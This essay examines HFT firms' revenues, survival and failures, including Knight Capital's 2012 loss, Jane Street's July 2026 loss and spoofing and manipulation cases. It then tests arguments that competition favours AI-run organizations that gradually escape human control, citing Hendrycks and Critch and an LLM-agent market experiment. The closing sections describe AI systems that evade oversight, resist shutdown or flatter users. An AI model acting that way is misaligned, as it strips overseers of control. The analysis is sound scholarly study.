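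### The results for 2025 and 2026

The three largest firms that report figures comparable with Virtu's are private, and most of what outsiders know about their results comes from anonymous sources or documents the firms give lenders. Reuters used both in a report that VCCircle published as *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). It put 2025 trading revenue at $39.6 billion for Jane Street, about $12.3 billion for Hudson River Trading and about $12.2 billion for Citadel Securities. JPMorgan Chase, the bank closest to Jane Street, made $35.8 billion. Jane Street had 3,500 employees and made about $11 million of revenue per employee.

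All three firms grew much larger in 2026. The table gives trading revenue in billions of dollars. A tilde marks a figure calculated by subtracting reported figures, and a dash marks a period with no reported figure.

| Period | Jane Street | Hudson River | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20.5 | – | 9.7 |
| 2025 | 39.6 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16.1 | – | ~4.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | ~39 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
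| Third quarter of 2026 | – | – | 3.4 |
| First nine months of 2026 | – | over 21 | over 15 |

Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities both had record revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Hudson River earned almost as much in those three months as in all of 2025, with a net profit of $7.4 billion. Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Citadel Securities more than tripled its revenue from a year earlier.

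The $39 billion figure for Jane Street's second quarter is much less certain. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, report that the firm had made more than $40 billion by the end of July, after losing about $15 billion that month. That implies about $55 billion by the end of June. Subtracting the $16.1 billion that IBTimes UK reports for the first quarter leaves about $39 billion for the second. This estimate holds only if the loss and the revenue follow the same accounting. If they do, Jane Street made about as much in that quarter as in its whole record year.

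Davies (2026), in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, writes that Citadel Securities was running 29 percent ahead for the year and that Hudson River's revenue was up 74 percent in the first nine months. Both growth rates circulated in November 2026 and should be treated with caution.

According to 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language Sing Tao Daily, Citadel Securities made more than $3.4 billion in net trading revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 29 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025. Earlier figures support that percentage. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities’ Second-Quarter Trading Revenue Slumps 8.4%* (2025) gives $5.77 billion for the first half of 2025, and the firm made $3.8 billion in the last quarter of that year. Subtracting both from the 2025 total leaves about $2.6 billion for the third quarter. Growth over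 nine months was far higher, with revenue rising at least 79 percent, from about $8.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to over $15 billion in the same months of 2026.

Hudson River's 74 percent increase fits a comparison of the first nine months of 2026 with all of 2025. Davies links to a Bloomberg report that the firm's revenue had passed $21 billion, and 74 percent more than its 2025 revenue of $12.3 billion is $21.4 billion. The increase can't be over the first nine months of 2025, because the firm would then have made about $12.1 billion by that September and only $0.2 billion in the final quarter, when its rivals made billions. The 74 percent may also describe the third quarter alone, as the 29 percent does. Either way, Hudson River earned more than twice as much per month in 2026 as in 2025.

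Such growth is weak evidence of selection, because the same market conditions probably helped all the firms. Davies describes 2026 as a year of choppy markets without a lasting trend, in which a market maker naturally ends up buying when prices dip and selling when they recover. Citadel Securities' revenue in the third quarter was less than half that of the second, a fall too sudden to be explained by a decline in the firm's capability.

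### Fast trading, slower trading and private stakes

The largest firms' results diverged in the second quarter of 2025. Citadel Securities' revenue fell by 8.4 percent to $2.39 billion. Jane Street's more than doubled to $10.1 billion, according to Capital Brief's *Jane Street beats JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs with record USD10.1b trading haul*. In *Trading titans diverge as Jane Street's prop push pays off*, the former analyst Ghose thinks directional bets probably explain the difference. Volatility dropped after early April, which is bad for market making, but anyone who owned shares would have gained from the strong rise in prices.

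Jane Street makes markets, owns stakes in AI developers such as Anthropic, and runs what Reuters calls a hedge-fund-like operation, which holds positions for weeks or months. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that $15.5 billion of the 2025 total came in the final quarter and that rising valuations of private holdings lifted the firm's profits.

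The July 2026 loss gives a rough idea of how large Jane Street's slower activities have become. If short-horizon trading stayed profitable that month, as the partner's note quoted by Doherty and colleagues suggests, the rest of the firm must have lost at least $15 billion, more than Citadel Securities earned from trading in all of 2025. Such large positions can also produce gains of that size, so Jane Street's lead over its rivals may have little to do with high-frequency trading.

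Citadel Securities' results are a clearer measure of market making than those of Jane Street or Hudson River, which both have hedge-fund-style units. Ken Griffin's hedge fund is a separate company, so its gains don't enter Citadel Securities' figures. Still, the firm's growth since 2024 doesn't show that it won more speed races. It also handles over a third of US retail share trades, and in early 2026 it began trading large blocks of shares for institutions. It competes with banks for that work and has recruited heavily from them.

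Virtu publishes the most detailed accounts, but they too need adjusting for one-off gains. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue from market making grew by 28 percent and made up about 85 percent of the total. Revenue from executing orders for clients, the business it built around ITG, fell by 19 percent because the earlier quarter used for comparison included a $67 million gain from selling a subsidiary. Without that gain, it rose by about 18 percent.

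Virtu and Citadel Securities now seem to be limited by how much they can afford to hold, as well as by how quickly they react. In the third quarter of 2026, Virtu's market making earned about $9 million a day, or 17 cents over the quarter for each dollar of the firm's $3.4 billion in trading capital. Citadel Securities earned about 16 cents in the same quarter for each dollar of the $21.8 billion it had at the end of 2025. With about six times the capital, it earned about six times as much. These figures cover only one quarter at two firms, and Citadel Securities has probably added capital since the end of 2025.

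### Turnover at the top

If competition replaced weak firms quickly, most of today's leading firms would probably be young. The table lists twelve of the best-known trading firms of 2026. Some, such as Susquehanna and Optiver, began as options traders and only partly fit the definition of an HFT firm.

| Firm | Founded | Age in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Optiver | 1986 | 23 |
| Susquehanna | 1987 | 22 |
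| IMC | 1989 | 20 |
| DRW | 1992 | 17 |
| Tower Research | 1998 | 11 |
| Jump Trading | 1999 | 10 |
| Jane Street | 2000 | 9 |
| Citadel Securities | 2002 | 7 |
| Hudson River Trading | 2002 | 7 |
| Flow Traders | 2004 | 5 |
| Virtu | 2008 | 1 |
| XTX Markets | 2015 | – |

Eleven of the twelve firms already existed at the 2009 peak, and only XTX was founded later. Half of the twelve are older than Jane Street. Getco and Knight are the large firms of 2009 that are missing from the group. Adding them to the eleven gives thirteen firms, two of which disappeared in seventeen years, or about 1 percent a year.

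That rate is certainly too low, because the eleven were listed for being prominent today, which excludes any firm that was large in 2009 and then shrank. Adding Chopper, RGM, Sun and Teza brings it to six of seventeen, or about 2.5 percent a year, but these four come to mind because they sold out. The true rate for established firms is unknown, but it would have to be several times higher than these estimates to resemble the rate for new businesses in the United States, about half of which close within five years. Young firms, however, fail more often in any industry.

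So "fast-selecting" fairly describes what happens to strategies and prices, but it is doubtful whether it describes what happens to companies. Their relative sizes do change quickly. Jane Street's revenue was 2.1 times that of Citadel Securities in 2024 and 3.2 times in 2025. If that growth came from a lasting trait, firms with the trait would make up a larger share of the industry even if no firm closed. But the growth could disappear in a bad month if it came from a rise in the value of Anthropic, and part of it may have disappeared in July 2026.

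Slow turnover among companies also limits how much selection could have changed the industry. Only a handful of large firms have exited since 2009, so a trait that slightly improves a firm's odds of surviving has had few chances to spread by this route. Most changes in these seventeen years, including the move into bonds, retail orders and slower trading, happened inside existing firms.

### What the largest firms share

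The largest firms all trade in many markets, employ many researchers, own a great deal of computing power and have built up a lot of capital. Hudson River Trading describes itself as a firm of mathematicians and scientists with one of the world's most sophisticated computing environments. XTX opened its own data center in Finland in November 2026. Jane Street has never taken outside capital, which according to Reuters allows it to take large positions and hold them until the risk pays off.

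These traits did not necessarily make the firms successful. Suppose an industry starts with 100 firms, 80 of which do serious research, and nine in ten firms fail whatever they do. Ten survive, and eight of them do research. Someone who studied only the survivors might credit their success to research, but 72 of the 90 failed firms, also 80 percent, did research too. Judging from the survivors alone is called survivorship bias, and it is hard to avoid in an industry where failed firms leave few records.

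What is known about the firms that left does not flatter the list of traits:

| Trait | Among the leading firms | Among the firms that left |
|---|---|---|
| Many markets | All twelve trade several kinds of instrument | Getco traded shares, futures, bonds and currencies on several continents |
| Research | Hudson River recruits mathematicians and physicists | A physicist founded Teza, and RGM built its business on scientific research |
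| Fast computing | Common to all | Getco was among the fastest firms of its time |
| Retained capital | Jane Street has no outside investors, but Citadel Securities sold a minority stake in 2022 | Getco and Knight both had outside investors; the others' capital is unknown |

Trading in many markets, doing research and having fast computers may all be necessary for success, because a firm without them might never have grown large enough to be noticed as either a winner or a loser. But they are not sufficient, since firms that had all three still sold their businesses.

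Quantitative hedge funds hire the same kinds of mathematicians and computer scientists as the trading firms and also depend on research and computing. According to Davies, they had a miserable 2026 while the market makers broke records. Their results differed that year because market makers earn money when other people change their minds, while hedge funds have to predict those changes.

There is a stronger case that capital helped firms survive than there is for the other traits, because the records of the failed firms do not contradict it and there is a plausible mechanism. A firm with large reserves can survive a loss that would close a smaller one, and can wait out lean years like those after 2009. Jane Street absorbed a loss of $15 billion and still sold bonds the following month. But large reserves may equally be a result of success. Virtu's trading capital grew from about $2 billion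 to $3.4 billion in about a year, through retained earnings and new borrowing, and lenders offer money most readily to firms that are already doing well. Separating cause from effect would require knowing how much capital each firm held in 2009, before the lean years, and comparing the firms that lasted with those that didn't. Knight was publicly listed and published its balance sheets, but the smaller firms that sold up were private, and their capital is unknown.

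## Case reports: failures, large losses and legal penalties

In August 2012, Knight Capital lost about a third of a year's revenue in 45 minutes. It needed a rescue within days and gave up its independence within a year. Jane Street lost about 38 percent of the previous year's revenue in July 2026, but it sold $14.6 billion of bonds about two weeks after the month ended. Comparing the two cases helps show which losses a trading firm can survive.

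### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The most detailed public account of Knight's failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings. In 2011 and 2012 the firm accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

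In the summer of 2012, Knight changed the router so that its customers could join a new New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop buying once an order was filled. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, it stopped after five purchases. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep buying indefinitely if switched on, and the new code used the same switch.

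| Date or time | Event |
|---|---|
| From July 27, 2012 | A technician installs the new code on seven of the router's eight servers and misses the last one |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | Automatic emails begin to report the error "Power Peg disabled"; staff receive 97 before the market opens |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without limit |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which activates Power Peg on those as well |
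| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders |

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute.

Several ordinary checks would have prevented or limited the failure. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, but Knight had no written procedure that required one. Staff generally did not read the automatic emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit and grew to more than 3,000 times that amount, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits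 or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies after large losses, but the router had nothing similar.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders. Its compliance staff had already concluded that the firm satisfied the SEC's market access rule, and its chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012.

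Knight was one of the largest firms in its market during the seven years in which Power Peg had no working counter. Competition can't remove a firm for a weakness that has not yet cost it any money. If a hidden fault has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, about 48 percent of the firms with that fault would get through seven years unharmed, and the fault would not show in their daily profits.

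### The rescue, and what survived it

Knight sold the unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount, and several retail brokers stopped sending it orders. On August 6, six investors, including Getco, provided $400 million for securities convertible into about 73 percent of the company. They paid the equivalent of $1.50 a share, when the stock had traded above $10 the day before the failure. Getco's takeover offer that December was worth $3.75 a share, which was two and a half times what the investors had paid but left earlier shareholders with a loss of almost two-thirds.

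Knight's customer business survived, first in KCG and later in Virtu, but its ownership and leadership changed. Getco's chief executive ran the merged firm, and Knight's chief executive left in July 2013. It is less clear how many of the engineers stayed. SMARS, the router that had nearly destroyed Knight, apparently stayed in use after the merger, since the SEC's order of October 2013 still describes it as one of the main systems Knight uses to reach the market.

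Knight counts as a firm exit, but its software remained in the industry. Any later improvement in its controls was mostly adaptation, some of it compulsory. The order required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, position limits and incident response, and to adopt the consultant's recommendations.

### Jane Street's July 2026

Jane Street lost the money over weeks, on positions held for much longer than a fast algorithm would hold them. Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fund bought shares in companies that supply memory chips, data centers and electricity, and bet against software companies that AI might replace, according to 聯合新聞網's *錯押亞股方向和AI基金 華爾街造市商Jane Street 7月慘賠150億美元*, a Taiwanese news report. These holdings covered several industries,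 but all of them depended on rapid growth in AI spending.

By the end of June, two memory companies, SanDisk and Micron, made up about a quarter of the fund's net assets. In July, SanDisk's shares fell 47 percent and Micron's fell 29 percent. The fund had borrowed heavily, so its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its shares to Ken Griffin's Citadel at a discount. IBTimes UK reports that the fund's portfolio lost 67 percent that month.

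Jane Street said that its stake was left flat for the year. If the stake fell by 67 percent in July, as the fund did, and Jane Street neither added nor withdrew money, the stake must have roughly tripled in the first half of the year. The stake is unlikely to explain the whole $15 billion. The fund had about $44 billion of net assets at the end of June, and 67 percent of that is about $30 billion, so Jane Street would have had to own half of the fund.

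Another part of the loss came from Asian shares outside the AI sector, which Jane Street had bought expecting them to rise. According to IBTimes UK, the firm's usual hedges failed to protect it because these shares fell gradually. 华尔街见闻's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, a Chinese report citing Reuters, adds that the firm lost largely on the same group of trades that had done unusually well in its record second quarter.

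People certainly chose the investment in Situational Awareness. It is less clear whether people or models chose the Asian shares, since some of Jane Street's slower trading is also quantitative. Many human stock pickers also did very badly in July. Zhen (2026), in *Asia stock-picking hedge funds set for record monthly loss, Goldman says*, reported that funds specializing in Asian shares were heading for their worst month on record, mainly because of crowded bets on AI. None of these reports attributes the losses to algorithms that trade within milliseconds. The internal note in which the firm praised short-horizon trading is not independent evidence, because it is the firm's own account from around the time it was borrowing billions from investors.

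Doherty and colleagues report that after the loss, Jane Street reduced risk even in strategies that had not caused it, although its trading capital had grown over the year. This is the response to a loss that the betting example supports. Jane Street survived July because it had already earned far more than it lost, not because it reduced risk, which it did only afterwards. Its profit for the first quarter alone was $10.3 billion, and its revenue for the year was still above $40 billion at the end of July.

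The firm kept taking large positions. *Jane Street more than doubled its Nvidia stake last quarter, filings reveal* (Chittum, 2026) covers the three months that began with the July loss. But such filings omit short positions, so the stake may have been a hedge or part of the firm's market making instead of a bet on Nvidia. Outsiders may also learn less about the next loss because, according to the Chinese report, Jane Street moved more of its debt to private lenders and accepted higher costs in return for disclosing less.

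### Fast losses and slow losses

The two firms' losses were similar relative to revenue, but Knight's was much larger relative to profit. Knight earned a profit of about $115 million on revenue of about $1.4 billion in 2011, so its 45-minute loss equaled four years of profit. Jane Street's loss equaled about four and a half months of profit at its early 2026 rate. Knight was also fragile because it depended on brokers who could send their orders elsewhere the same day, but its customer business probably made it worth rescuing. A firm that trades only its own money has no customers to lose, but it also has much less for a rescuer to buy.

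Capital also protects a firm well only when a loss develops slowly enough for people to react. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so another $460 million of capital would have given it about 45 more minutes. Jane Street lost about $700 million per trading day on average, so its managers had weeks to sell. When fast software fails, extra capital gives a firm very little time, and the firm depends on automatic limits.

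Borrowing can remove this advantage of long-held positions. Situational Awareness held its shares for months, but once its collateral ran short, its lenders decided how quickly it had to sell. Its net assets had fallen to about $10 billion by the end of July.

### The Indian case against Jane Street

Knight broke a rule by accident, whereas the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, has accused Jane Street of breaking one deliberately. SEBI's interim order of July 3, 2025 alleges that the firm manipulated Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, on days when options on the index expired. The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* reports 21 days of alleged manipulation between January 2023 and May 2025.

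The payout of an index option depends on the level of the index when the option expires. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* summarizes the allegation that Jane Street bought shares and futures to hold the index up while building much larger option positions that would profit if it fell. For example, a firm might spend heavily on bank shares in the morning and push the index up by 1 percent. Options that pay when the index falls would become cheaper, and the firm would buy many of them. In the afternoon it would sell the shares, and the index would drop back. The firm would lose a little on the shares and gain far more on the options.

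Jane Street denies manipulating the index and calls the trades conventional index arbitrage. If options imply a higher value for the index than the shares do, an arbitrageur sells the index through options and buys the shares. The alleged scheme involves the same kinds of trade, so a list of trades is not enough to distinguish the two. One useful test is the relative size of the positions, since an arbitrageur's should roughly offset each other, while a manipulator wants the option position to be much larger. Another is whether the firm's own trades moved the index in the direction that helped its options. Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* that the firm's lawyers argued in October 2026 that bank shares had sometimes moved against its trades. SEBI's lawyers replied that the firm had still not clearly explained how it traded.

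The earlier history supports both sides. According to Mint, India's National Stock Exchange examined the trades in November 2024 and SEBI's surveillance department in December, and both reportedly found no proof of manipulation. The exchange still sent Jane Street a caution notice in February 2025. In *Jane Street to SAT*, Tiwari reports the firm's explanation that it stopped trading for a few weeks, asked what counted as too large a position, and resumed when it received no clarification. A cautious firm might have waited for an answer, but regulators should also specify the limits they want firms to obey.

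No tribunal has decided whether Jane Street manipulated the index. The firm's appeal concerns only which documents SEBI must hand over. In September 2025, the Securities Appellate Tribunal told SEBI to justify withholding them (Republic Business, *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents*, 2025). After further hearings, the tribunal reserved its decision on October 21, 2026 (Tiwari, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026).

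SEBI barred Jane Street from Indian markets but lifted the ban on July 18, 2025, after the firm deposited the alleged unlawful gain of $567 million in escrow. In September 2025 the firm was still choosing to stay out. The lost business probably matters more than the deposit. By SEBI's count, Jane Street made about $4.3 billion in India between January 2023 and March 2025, or roughly $160 million a month. At that rate, four months outside India cost more than the deposit. Yet even if Jane Street left India permanently, it would remain in business elsewhere, and its worldwide revenue nearly doubled in the year of the ban.

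The case also does not seem to have ended this kind of trading. The New Indian Express's *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports SEBI action against two related Indian firms that allegedly used futures trades to distort prices and profit from options on smaller stocks.

### A settled case of spoofing

In spoofing, a trader misleads others about supply and demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Suppose a trader wants to sell 10 futures contracts for slightly more than buyers are offering. The trader posts that order openly and adds orders to buy 500 contracts at lower prices. Other firms' programs detect far more buying interest than selling interest, predict a rise and buy the 10 contracts. The trader then cancels the orders for 500. AFM found this kind of order-book imbalance among the inputs to trading models, so other automated firms are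 likely victims.

Tower Research, one of the twelve leading firms of 2026, settled a spoofing case in November 2019. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, three Tower traders spoofed share-index futures thousands of times between March 2012 and December 2013. The firm agreed to pay about $67 million, made up of a $24.4 million fine, $32.6 million in compensation for other traders and $10.5 million in surrendered gains. The Justice Department deferred criminal prosecution of the firm. Two of the three traders pleaded guilty in separate cases.

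In this case, legal action removed the traders but left the firm in place. A large firm can dismiss a guilty team and keep its other teams, capital and computers. This is harder when the trader and the firm are effectively the same, as with Michael Coscia, the owner of a small company, Panther Energy Trading, who received a three-year prison sentence for spoofing in 2016.

### Penalties compared with revenue

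The table compares the payments in the three main cases. Jane Street's payment is a deposit pending a decision, though some newspapers call it a penalty.

| Case | Payment | Compared with annual revenue | Compared with the gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2013 | $12 million | 0.9% of 2011 revenue | 2.6% of the loss from the failure |
| Tower, 2019 | $67 million | Revenue not public | About six times the surrendered gains |
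| Jane Street in India, 2025 | $567 million, in escrow | 1.4% of 2025 revenue | Equal to the alleged unlawful gain |

Knight lost nearly 40 times as much in the market as it paid in its $12 million fine. A fine of that size could hardly deter a firm more than the failure itself. The SEC (2013) announced the settlement as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, when Knight already belonged to KCG.

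Deliberate violations are different, because a firm that escapes detection keeps the money. If a firm has to pay six times its unlawful gain when regulators catch it, breaking the rule is profitable on average as long as they catch it less than one time in six. If it only has to return the gain, as SEBI's deposit would require, it loses nothing on average however often they catch it. These calculations leave out legal costs, damage to the firm's reputation and exclusion from markets, and SEBI has told the tribunal that its final order could be much wider. Delay also weakens the deterrent effect of a penalty. Tower paid six years after its traders had stopped breaking the rules, long enough for several smaller firms to sell their businesses to rivals for ordinary commercial reasons.

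None of the three payments was large enough to close the firm. There is stronger evidence that the law can push a firm out of one market, remove particular people or force the firm to improve its controls than that the law removes large firms.

### Reliable controls or enough capital

Knight is the case that best supports the theory that selection favors reliable organizations. A check by a second person would have cost almost nothing, and without it a leading firm lost its independence. Tyler Capital gave up half a day's business to avoid that kind of risk when its cables broke. If serious software faults are common and do their damage quickly, careless firms should gradually disappear.

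However, Knight had survived an earlier mistake. In October 2011 it lost $7.5 million, which it could easily afford, and the same managers carried on. Ten months later, with much the same weaknesses in its controls, it lost about sixty times as much. Jane Street's hedges also failed in July 2026, on a far larger scale, but the firm stayed in business because it was rich. These cases suggest that competition removes firms whose losses exceed their capital, and that a large firm can survive poor controls and fines for years.

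Reliable controls probably matter most for errors in fast software, which can quickly exhaust any realistic amount of capital. Capital is most important for surviving slow losses and penalties. Penalties come after years of negotiation and seldom exceed what a successful firm earns in a few weeks. A firm with plenty of capital but weak automatic limits could therefore look robust until its software fails.

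### Why famous cases cannot give rates

Thirteen large firms followed from 2009 to 2026 had one failure like Knight's in about 200 firm-years, which suggests a rate of 0.5 percent a year. But if such failures are independent, a single event is statistically compatible with any rate between about 0.01 and 2.8 percent a year. An industry of this size would see one such failure in several centuries at the lowest rate and one about every three years at the highest.

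Even an exact rate would not show whether good controls help unless we also knew how many surviving firms had the same weaknesses. If nine of the other twelve firms also let a single technician install code without a check in 2012, Knight was mainly unlucky. If none of them did, its failure would be much better evidence that controls matter. The SEC examined Knight closely because it had failed, and a similar search at a healthy firm might also turn up ignored emails and old code.

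Choosing well-known cases biases the sample in other ways. Disasters that controls prevent rarely make the news, and firms have little reason to publish small errors. The SEC's order mentions Knight's 2011 mistake as background to the larger one. Tyler Capital's shutdown became public because the firm had let sociologists study it. Spoofing cases include only traders whom regulators caught, and the Indian case may turn out to involve no violation.

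US broker-dealers have to review their market access controls every year, and exchanges know which firms send mistaken orders. Regulators could test the two readings more directly by comparing those records with the firms' later survival, allowing for each firm's starting capital.

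## The argument from trading firms to other organizations run by AI

When Knight Capital failed, other people took over the company. But several researchers expect competition among organizations run by AI to favor those that seek resources, act fast and gradually shed human control.

### Why competition might favor AI that people don't control

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection can occur outside biology because it needs only variation among individuals, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and some variants that spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones, and copy designs that work for their rivals.

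Hendrycks expects companies to check an AI system carefully at first, drop the checks for efficiency after months or years without a correction, and later give it vague goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A system whose only rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" generally does better than one that must never break it, because it has more options. People are also more likely to switch off a system that is easy to switch off than one entangled in a company's daily operations. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning they help a system spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand.

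In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and that this dependence will weaken as AI replaces workers. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose to firms that delegate more, and investors to move their capital to businesses that can grow by copying software. Their argument doesn't assume that any AI seeks power. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) also expect autonomous, adaptive systems to have an advantage over systems with people in the loop. They list selection pressures among seven factors that could make groups of AI agents dangerous.

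The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this argument through stories in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In both, a network of companies eventually no longer needs people and uses up the resources people need to live. Competition keeps the process going whichever company takes the next step, so correcting or closing a single company doesn't stop it.

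None of these arguments rests on evidence from trading firms. Hendrycks lists trading securities among the tasks that companies already give to AI. Kulveit and colleagues include automated trading in a similar list and warn that financial markets might become too fast for people to take part. Hammond and colleagues use trading as an example of a high-stakes task for AI agents and suggest learning from the regulation of financial markets. Critch, who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street, describes in his essay an automated organization that gets rich on the stock market, but he gives no example from high-frequency trading.

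Meeting the three conditions for selection doesn't settle which traits will spread. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

*z* is an individual's trait, *w* is the individual's growth relative to the average, and Δ*z* is any change in the trait. The first term, the covariance, measures selection, and the second measures adaptation. In the earlier example of two firms with latencies of 10 and 100 microseconds, the first term is −18 microseconds when the fast firm gains share. When the slow firm upgrades instead, the first term is zero and the second is −18 microseconds. The equation holds for any trait, including caution and obedience to people. It does not establish whether firms that give up human control grow faster, which is a factual question.

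### Replies, and an experiment with AI agents

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the wish to dominate is typical of organisms that evolved by competing to survive. People select AI for usefulness, which favors submissive systems that flatter their users. On this view, the danger is that a chatbot will confirm someone's unhealthy beliefs, rather than seize power. Hendrycks also expects flattery, because a system can spread just by appearing useful. The two accounts differ mainly on what happens later. If AI-run companies eventually choose which AI to buy, pleasing human users may no longer be what makes a system spread.

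In another reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Trading offers a small example of a limit to progress. Microwave signals between Chicago and New Jersey already travel at nearly the speed of light, so nobody can buy much more speed on that route.

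In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on working AI agents. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same problem involving multiplication of five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

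In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each output token (a word or part of a word) cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent with an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In a comparison group without money, they replaced two agents at random each round. The table shows averages over ten runs.

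| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Charging for tokens nearly destroyed accuracy, although accuracy itself had no price. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The agents received no feedback and never learned the payment rule, so none of them could have planned this. An AI-run company could lose its openness to human control in the same way if the habits that keep it open also cost money.

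### Four premises

An argument from trading firms to other organizations run by AI needs four premises:

1. Software makes most of a trading firm's decisions.
2. Selection among trading firms is strong.
3. The winners' traits result from that selection.
4. The same traits would win in other industries.

Software makes nearly all of a trading firm's decisions by count, but people still decide what the firm trades, how much it risks and when to shut a system down. The warnings about AI mostly concern decisions like these, so a critic could say that trading firms have never tried what the warnings describe. One reply is that software has taken over some of the work people used to do. Prediction models have replaced many hand-written rules, and at Tyler Capital the software devised the strategies. The evidence supports a narrower premise, that competition removes people from a decision when their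 delay costs more than their judgment adds.

The claim that selection is strong is harder to defend, at least for established firms. Perhaps 1 to 2.5 percent of large trading firms close or sell up each year, though the true rate is uncertain. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the market that charged for tokens replaced about 10 percent of its agents every round, or 2.5 replacements per place over the whole run. Even at 2.5 percent a year, trading firms would need a century to match that turnover. Critch can reply that his process doesn't require firms to close, because it works just as well if they copy each other. Copying would put most of the change in the second term of the Price equation. It would also leave more room for choice, since managers could refuse to copy a rival and accept lower profits.

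Firms that keep people in charge would disappear quickly only if human oversight were expensive. In a simple model, two groups of firms start with equal capital, earn the same returns and reinvest everything, but one spends 1 percent of its capital a year on oversight. After ten years that group still has 47 percent of the combined capital, and its share takes 69 years to fall to a third. If oversight costs 20 percent a year, its share falls to about 10 percent in ten years.

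The winners' traits may have causes other than selection. Firms that left the industry also had fast computers, good researchers and many markets, and some of the winners' growth came from volatile prices or private investments. The evidence is strongest for speed, because firms that gained rank after the Stockholm upgrades earned more, but only seven firms changed rank. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the random-replacement group, which had no selection. That was about half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. With ten runs, chance could explain the 29 points, but so could a tendency of the model to write more careful instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt. Without the random-replacement group, all 57 points would have seemed to come from selection. The trading evidence has no comparable group of firms that grow and close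 at random.

Even if selection produced the winners' traits in trading, other industries may reward different ones. The two markets in the experiment began with similar agents and ended with opposite kinds, only because they charged for different things. A defender of the argument can drop the claim about speed and make a more general one, that whatever raises the measured result will spread and that qualities nobody pays for may become less common. This is much more plausible, but it no longer predicts that AI-run organizations will seek power, because the outcome depends on what owners, customers and regulators measure and charge for.

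### How trading differs from other businesses

A trading firm knows every evening how much it made. An AI-run hospital or law firm might need years to find out whether its decisions were good, so trading probably overstates how quickly selection would work elsewhere. It probably also overstates how easily owners can keep control. A trading firm's owners can step in the day a program starts losing money, whereas an AI whose results are hard to judge could do badly for a long time while appearing useful.

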